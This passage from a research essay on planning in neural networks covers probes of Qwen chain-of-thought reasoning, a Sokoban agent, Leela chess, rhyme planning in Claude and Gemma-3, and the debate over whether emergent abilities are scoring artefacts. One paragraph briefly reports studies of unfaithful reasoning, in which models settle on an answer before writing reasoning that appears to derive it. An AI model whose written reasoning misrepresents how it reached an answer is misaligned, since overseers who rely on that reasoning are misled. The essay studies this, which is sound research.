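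Parity gives the clearest result. The model counts through the digits in writing, and the table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Point in the written count | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
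| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

All the digits are in the prompt. After the second-to-last one, the model needs only the last digit to determine the answer, but the probe shows no sign that the model has used it yet. In Cycle, the probe likewise detects the answer only once the written reasoning has reached a complete path or cycle.

Parity is an extreme case because transformers are known to do poorly on it without written steps. Both models scored close to chance on Parity and Cycle when they had to answer directly. A model that can write its steps down also has less need to look ahead. GPT-5.4 completed seven steps without written reasoning in *The Depth Ceiling*, so a short horizon in a chain of thought doesn't necessarily show how far a model could look ahead without one.

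The probes for later tokens gave similar results. In the trained 7B model, the probes' top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth. It declined less on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern and a later token may be easy to predict without any plan. Accuracy was considerably lower for Qwen3-32B, but its reasoning was also much longer and less regular, so this doesn't establish that it plans less than the smaller model.

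On Parity and the subsequence task, probes predicted the length of the reasoning quite well from early hidden states. These are only apparent exceptions, because the length of the reasoning in both tasks is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already read. On Cycle, where the length depends on the distance between the two nodes, the probes predicted it poorly. A probe can therefore appear to find a plan for a whole response when it has found a property of the question.

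### Answers that come before the reasoning

On tasks that test knowledge, such as CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probes could often predict the final answer with some success within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough impression of the answer, because on almost all tasks the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly, and much less accurate than the model after it had reasoned. The comparison shows that a full answer usually isn't readable at the start, but it doesn't show what the early signal consists of, since a model that answers directly can do further computation at the position where it answers.

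Other evidence suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning, as in the experiments Maar and colleagues cite in which models were nudged towards an answer. Hanna and Ameisen mention examples of unfaithful reasoning from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude, where the model plans towards a single-token answer. Hanna and Ameisen could not study this behaviour in Qwen-3 because the models up to 14 billion parameters struggle with it. Xu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the beginning of a chain of thought predicted the final answer.

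These findings are easier to reconcile with a short horizon because the model can sometimes represent an answer early without working through any later steps. It can read the answer from a hint in the prompt, and it may be able to recall the answer to a familiar question. It can't recall the count in a Parity problem, so it has to compute it, largely in the text it writes.

A test by Xu and colleagues supports this division. They let a model write five tokens of reasoning and measured how evenly the probe's probability was spread over the 20 possible answer tokens. If the probability was concentrated enough at any of the five positions, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer immediately. With a strict threshold, they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but never on Parity. Across all tasks, they did so on only 2.8%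 of questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. For the trained 7B model, the share was 13.3%, and accuracy fell by 0.47 points.

For some easy questions, then, the written reasoning made little difference to the answer, and a probe could identify these questions almost immediately. But probes cannot show whether the early answer shaped the reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to replace the early representation of one answer with that of another and see whether the model argued for the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method to test whether a planned rhyme shaped the rest of Claude's line.

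## Whether planning comes in degrees

The Sokoban agent represents box pushes fifty steps away, while a language model counting digits in writing shows no sign of the answer until it reaches the last digit. Perhaps both systems plan and the agent just plans more. Or perhaps the agent runs a planning algorithm and the language model, on that task, doesn't run one at all. The main cases differ in several respects at once:

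| System | Steps ahead | Evidence that the system uses the plan | Rival lines | Effect of size, passes or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-climbing transformer | 5 edges, or more by joining stored pieces | Swapping activations causes errors at the expected distances | None | One more edge per layer |
| Sokoban agent | About 50 | Edits send the agent or a box along another route | Two routes, one of which suppresses the other | Plans improve with extra passes |
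| Leela's chess network | 3 moves, often 5, faintly 7 | Patching a future move's square makes the right first move less likely | Two candidates, with no known comparison of where they lead | Causal tests on one network only |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | About 7 words | Injecting a word changes the line's ending and the words before it | Two candidate words, comparison untested | Not measured |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhymes | About 8 tokens | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Untested | No such effect at 1B, 4B or 12B |
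| Qwen-3, articles | 2 tokens | Changing features for the noun changes the article | Untested | Recall of *an* rises from zero to above 0.8 |
| Large language models, star graphs | 5 to 7 | Correct answers only | Untested | Deeper after training on mixed depths |
| Qwen models, written reasoning | Often one step | None, only probes | Untested | Not measured |

Steps aren't comparable across the systems. Fifty steps in Sokoban may include a long push down a corridor, while five moves in chess include two replies by an opponent. The systems therefore can't be ranked on one scale from the table, although each can still be graded on its own.

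### Depth

In Leela, patching a future move's square generally has less effect the further away the move is, and the seventh move is near the limit, which looks like planning that fades by degrees. However, Cruz found that one attention head responds to the same pattern of captures whether it comes early or late in a line. That suggests a single mechanism with a limited reach, at least for lines of that kind.

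The Sokoban agent is a clearer example because researchers have read the operation from its weights. A kernel extends a route by one square, and the network applies the same kernel again on the next pass. Bush and colleagues found evidence that plans improve during extra passes because the agent searches deeper. They also saw it form plans on boards unlike those in training, including boards with extra boxes, with walls that appeared or vanished during play, or with no agent. Memorised layouts would be less likely to transfer this well.

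How far ahead this network plans depends largely on how many times it has repeated an operation. That number can grow gradually even if a network either has the operation or lacks it. Planning depth also depends on the strength of the weights, since activation fades along a long route.

Training can also change planning depth without any change in architecture. Xu and colleagues argue this in *The Depth Ceiling*, citing the deeper planning of networks trained on mixed depths. A short horizon may therefore reflect what a model had the chance to learn, so it is poor evidence of a weaker kind of mechanism.

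### Strength, frequency and completeness

The causal strength of a plan almost has to come in degrees, because researchers measure it on a continuous scale and a network adds many influences together. Leela's last layer, for example, can outweigh a solution that its lookahead mechanism supports. So a mechanism can be fully present and still have only an intermediate effect on the output.

Evidence about how often a network plans is harder to interpret. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that a small intervention on Leela often reduced the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but in other puzzles it did nothing. This could mean that the lookahead mechanism is active in only some puzzles, or that it is always active but only sometimes matters.

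The strongest evidence that planning comes in degrees is that a model can have only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves earlier than backward planning as Qwen-3 models grow, so a model can meet one half of their definition of planning but not the other. The 4B and 8B models also have working connections from a noun to its article that they don't activate reliably. These cases don't fit well into a strict division between models that plan and models that don't. A strict division could still apply to the separate parts of the mechanism, if each part were either present or absent.

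### Two apparent jumps

Rhyme planning in Gemma-3 seems to support the view that planning does not come in degrees. When Ma and Rui patched activations at the line break, 67% of rhymes changed in the 27B model and at most 1% in the smaller ones. Within the 27B model, patching up to three attention heads had almost no effect, while patching five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

Neither result looks like a gradual increase. But each sample counts as either a success or a failure, and this kind of scoring can make a gradual change look like a jump.

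### Emergence and the choice of measure

The same problem is central to a wider debate about large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the output. Suppose that a model's average error per token (its cross-entropy loss) falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*:

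*E*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)ᵅ, with *c* > 0 and α < 0.

The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−*E*(*N*)), which also changes smoothly. If an answer counts as correct only when all *n* of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability *p*ⁿ. For a long answer, this probability stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong tokens, *n*(1 − *p*), declines smoothly.

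"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, the accuracy of GPT-3 models seemed to jump with size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced such a jump in image classifiers by counting a success only when a network got several images right in a row.

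Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out real jumps, but they name three conditions that can produce a false one: a measure that distorts the error rate, too few test questions to detect rare successes, and too few large models. All three are relevant to the evidence on planning.

### A plan of seven steps

The same calculation applies to a plan in which every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.80, a seven-step plan succeeds with probability 0.80⁷, or about 0.21.

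| Success per step | Seven-step plans that succeed | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 21% | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 48% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 0.07 |

If researchers credit a model with seven-step planning when it succeeds more than half the time, they will conclude that it lacks the ability at 0.90 accuracy per step and has it at 0.95, even though the only change is that the error rate per step has halved.

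The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue for tokens. The assumption may be even less accurate for planning, where the same component can carry out several steps. If all seven steps always failed together, a model with a success rate of 0.80 per step would complete 80% of its plans. If errors only tend to occur together, the figure should lie between 21% and 80%.

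A jump in success on whole tasks can matter even when smooth progress on single steps explains it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that we often care about the all-or-nothing result itself. One bad push in a Sokoban plan can leave the level unsolvable, even if every other push is right. The paper also warns of hindsight bias, because researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

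All-or-nothing scoring can also affect what a model learns when only the final answer earns a reward, as in *The Depth Ceiling*. At a success rate of 0.50 per step, genuine seven-step plans would succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, so the model would have little to learn from. At 0.90, about 48% would succeed, which would give it plenty. A difference of degree in reliability could therefore decide whether training produces the full method, and the resulting gap between models would be a real difference in what they learned, not just an effect of the scoring.

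### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Several later studies looked for jumps using the kind of measure Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Besides accuracy, it recorded the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value.

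*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports sudden changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This makes it harder to attribute the suddenness to any one measure, though a change in a model's output text doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

The most useful reply for the question of planning is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The study trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

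To check that exact-match scoring had not created the two groups, they scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. This measure is continuous but, like exact match, gives a good score only if the model predicts every digit well. The two groups still appeared under this measure.

They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group still failed, while another scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around the guessing level or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss,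 which is a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group (*p* < 0.001).

A gradual rise in the chance of success can therefore look like a sudden jump when researchers train only one model at each size. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher with one model of each size could easily see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The researcher might then conclude that the ability appears between the two sizes, even though smaller models can also learn it, just less often.

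Zhao and colleagues found a minimum depth for extending addition to longer numbers. No one-layer model could do it, however wide, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger. The study covered addition and answer format, so it shows that this pattern is possible in planning but not that it occurs there.

Two reviews take a similar middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps in behaviour but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers have seen sharp transitions during a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It does not settle which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

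### Rescoring the jumps in Gemma-3

The calculation for seven-step plans doesn't apply to the rhyme results, because a rhyme is a single outcome, but a threshold could still explain them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score *Z* rises smoothly with model size but a test records only whether *Z* exceeds a fixed value τ. The share of successes can then rise sharply.

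For the five heads, log odds can replace this score. Suppose that the log odds of the new rhyme are −8 without any patch and that patching each head raises them by about 1.57. The new rhyme would then appear in about 0.2% of samples with one head patched, 0.8% with two, 4% with three and 46% with five. That is close to what Ma and Rui observed, even though each head adds the same amount to the log odds. The starting value of −8 is invented, so the example doesn't show that the heads work this way, but it does show that the jump from three heads to five isn't evidence of a switch.

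Patching up to ten heads had about the same effect as patching five, and in the stricter path-patching test the share of changed rhymes fell from 57% with five heads to 32% with fifteen. Rhyme information therefore seems to reach the line break through a small set of heads, which is better evidence of a distinct mechanism than the jump.

The same check applies to the difference between model sizes. If the log odds rose by 4 with every doubling of model size and reached 67% at 27B, the share would be about 2% at 12B and practically zero at 4B and 1B. With 100 samples per model, a true rate of 2% produces no successes about 13% of the time. The data are thus compatible with a steep but smooth rise that the test could have missed in the smaller models.

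A smooth rise with model size still wouldn't explain why steering at the line break works in the smaller Gemma2 9B. Chance might explain it if the site, like the abilities that Zhao and colleagues studied, forms in only some training runs. Nobody has trained several copies of either model to test this.

The shift near layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the threshold, because the location of the information changes as well as the size of an effect. By contrast, the rhyme information that a probe can read at the line break grows steadily across the four Gemma-3 sizes, so it may build up gradually before a model relies on it.

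### How averages hide a switch

The opposite mistake is to infer a gradual mechanism from a smooth average. Suppose a lookahead mechanism in a chess network either works fully on a puzzle or not at all, and that disabling it where it works lowers the log odds of the right move by 2.0.

| Future move | Puzzles in which the mechanism works | Average reduction in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 80% | 1.6 |
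| Fifth | 40% | 0.8 |
| Seventh | 10% | 0.2 |

The same averages could come from a mechanism that works in every puzzle but weakens with distance, or from one that works in some puzzles and not in others. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether the effects in individual puzzles form one group or two. Cruz's division by puzzle type partly does this. The fifth move's square matters a great deal in some types and hardly at all in others, so an average over all puzzles would mix quite different cases.

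The smooth rise in recall of *an* has the same weakness. For any one noun, a Qwen-3 model's top choice is either *an* or something else. If the models start choosing *an* for some nouns at 4 billion parameters, for others at 8 billion and for others at 14 billion, average recall over the 105 nouns will rise gradually even though the result for each noun changes abruptly. The number of active planning features suggests that the change within a noun is less abrupt, but those counts are also averages.

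In Sokoban, the average quality of the agent's plans improves steadily over 15 extra passes. But in the level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, one route suppressed the other at the sixth pass. If this suppression happens at different passes in different levels, an average over 1,000 levels will hide how abrupt it is. Averaging over training runs has the same effect. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common result across runs jumped.

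Combining different kinds of input in one curve can also create a false jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of easy and hard problems, whose separate curves are smoother than the combined one. It recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears under a different measure, problem set or prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. The same checks are worth making when a curve looks smooth.

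### A continuum

Jenner comes closest to treating planning as a continuum, with his guess that lookahead in Leela never switches off completely.

This view fits how training works. Training changes weights in small steps, so even a clean algorithm must develop from connections that were once too weak to matter. The view also fits the partly formed mechanisms in the 4B and 8B Qwen-3 models. But its general form is hard to test, because if lookahead is always present at some level, finding no effect in a puzzle never counts against it.

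### A distinct algorithm

Ma and Rui call the formation of a planning site "a distinct emergent phenomenon" that depends on the model's scale and architecture. The critic who attributes Leela's play to multi-move patterns takes a stricter view, that a network that has learned to search can discard much of its stored knowledge.

The five heads in Gemma-3-27B and the winner-takes-all weights in the Sokoban agent both support the first version. But a distinct mechanism can appear gradually and work better in some cases than in others. Gemma2 9B makes it unlikely that the mechanism appears at a simple threshold in model size. The critic's requirement also seems too strict, since the Sokoban agent compares routes while relying on learned shortcuts such as a preference for straight lines.

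### A discrete mechanism with graded use

On the third view, a network either has a particular mechanism or lacks it, but the mechanism's depth, reliability and influence vary. Cruz's results on Leela suggest this view, because the same head handles similar patterns at different distances, with a strength that varies by distance. But Cruz does not defend it as a general theory.

Hanna and Ameisen apply a related idea to language models. They expect "piecemeal planning abilities", with a separate mechanism for each kind of task. Larger models have room for more of these mechanisms, and training favours those that are common or reduce the loss most. Overall planning ability could then grow smoothly as a model acquires more mechanisms. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a broader hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn discrete skills and can do a complex task once they have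 all the skills it requires.

Zhao and colleagues defend the closest equivalent to an all-or-nothing view of planning, but for capabilities in general. They write that each model "firmly either *knows* or *does not know*" a concept, while the probability of learning it changes continuously with size. But the accuracy of their successful runs also rose gradually, so those runs still differed in degree.

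The third position fits best in Sokoban, where researchers know both the operation and what limits its reach. It is a reasonable reading of the chess results, although the algorithm there is unknown. It needs amending for articles in Qwen-3, where the mechanism is neither simply present nor simply absent, since it exists in parts and responds to a fivefold boost. One could say that each part is discrete, but if the parts can be made smaller and smaller, the claim no longer rules anything out.

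The positions predict different results when researchers measure a plan's effect on a continuous scale, separately for each input and training run. If planning is a continuum, the effects should form a single spread with many intermediate values. If it is a distinct algorithm that always works equally well, they should form two tight groups. If it is a discrete mechanism used to varying degrees, they should also form two groups, but with a wide spread among the cases where the mechanism works. Ma and Rui's results hint at such a spread, since the success rate at the best layer of Gemma-3-27B varied widely between pairs of lines, but five pairs are too few to show the full distribution.

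### Gaps between sizes and checkpoints

Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma-3 models between 12 and 27 billion parameters. If the planning site depends on size at all, it could appear anywhere in that range, suddenly or gradually. The feature circuits for Qwen-3 cover five sizes, too few to distinguish a smooth curve from a series of jumps. Each size is also a single training run, so testing more sizes wouldn't by itself separate the effect of scale from chance differences between runs.

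Training checkpoints are another way to watch a mechanism form, because only the amount of training differs between them. Bush and colleagues studied 50 checkpoints, but all of them came from one agent. They found a correlation between readable plans and the benefit of extra thinking time, which doesn't show whether the plans or the benefit appeared suddenly.

Even with many checkpoints, the measure can mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the winner-takes-all mechanism with the ratio (*s* − *x*)/(|*s*| + |*x*|), where *s* is a direction's average weight to itself and *x* is its average weight to rivals. If *s* goes from −0.01 to 0.01 while *x* goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the ratio rises from −1 to +1, its full range, although the weights have barely changed. If the weights then grow to 1 and −1, the ratio stays at +1. It therefore shows when the pattern of signs appeared, but not when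 the weights became large enough for the mechanism to choose between routes.

The evidence for planned rhymes and articles comes from finished models, with at most a comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions. Researchers therefore don't know whether the five heads in Gemma-3-27B began to carry the rhyme at the same time or one after another. Training such a model many times would be extremely expensive. Zhao and colleagues' cheaper method might help if researchers reset those heads to many random starting points, trained each copy further and checked how often the planning site came back.
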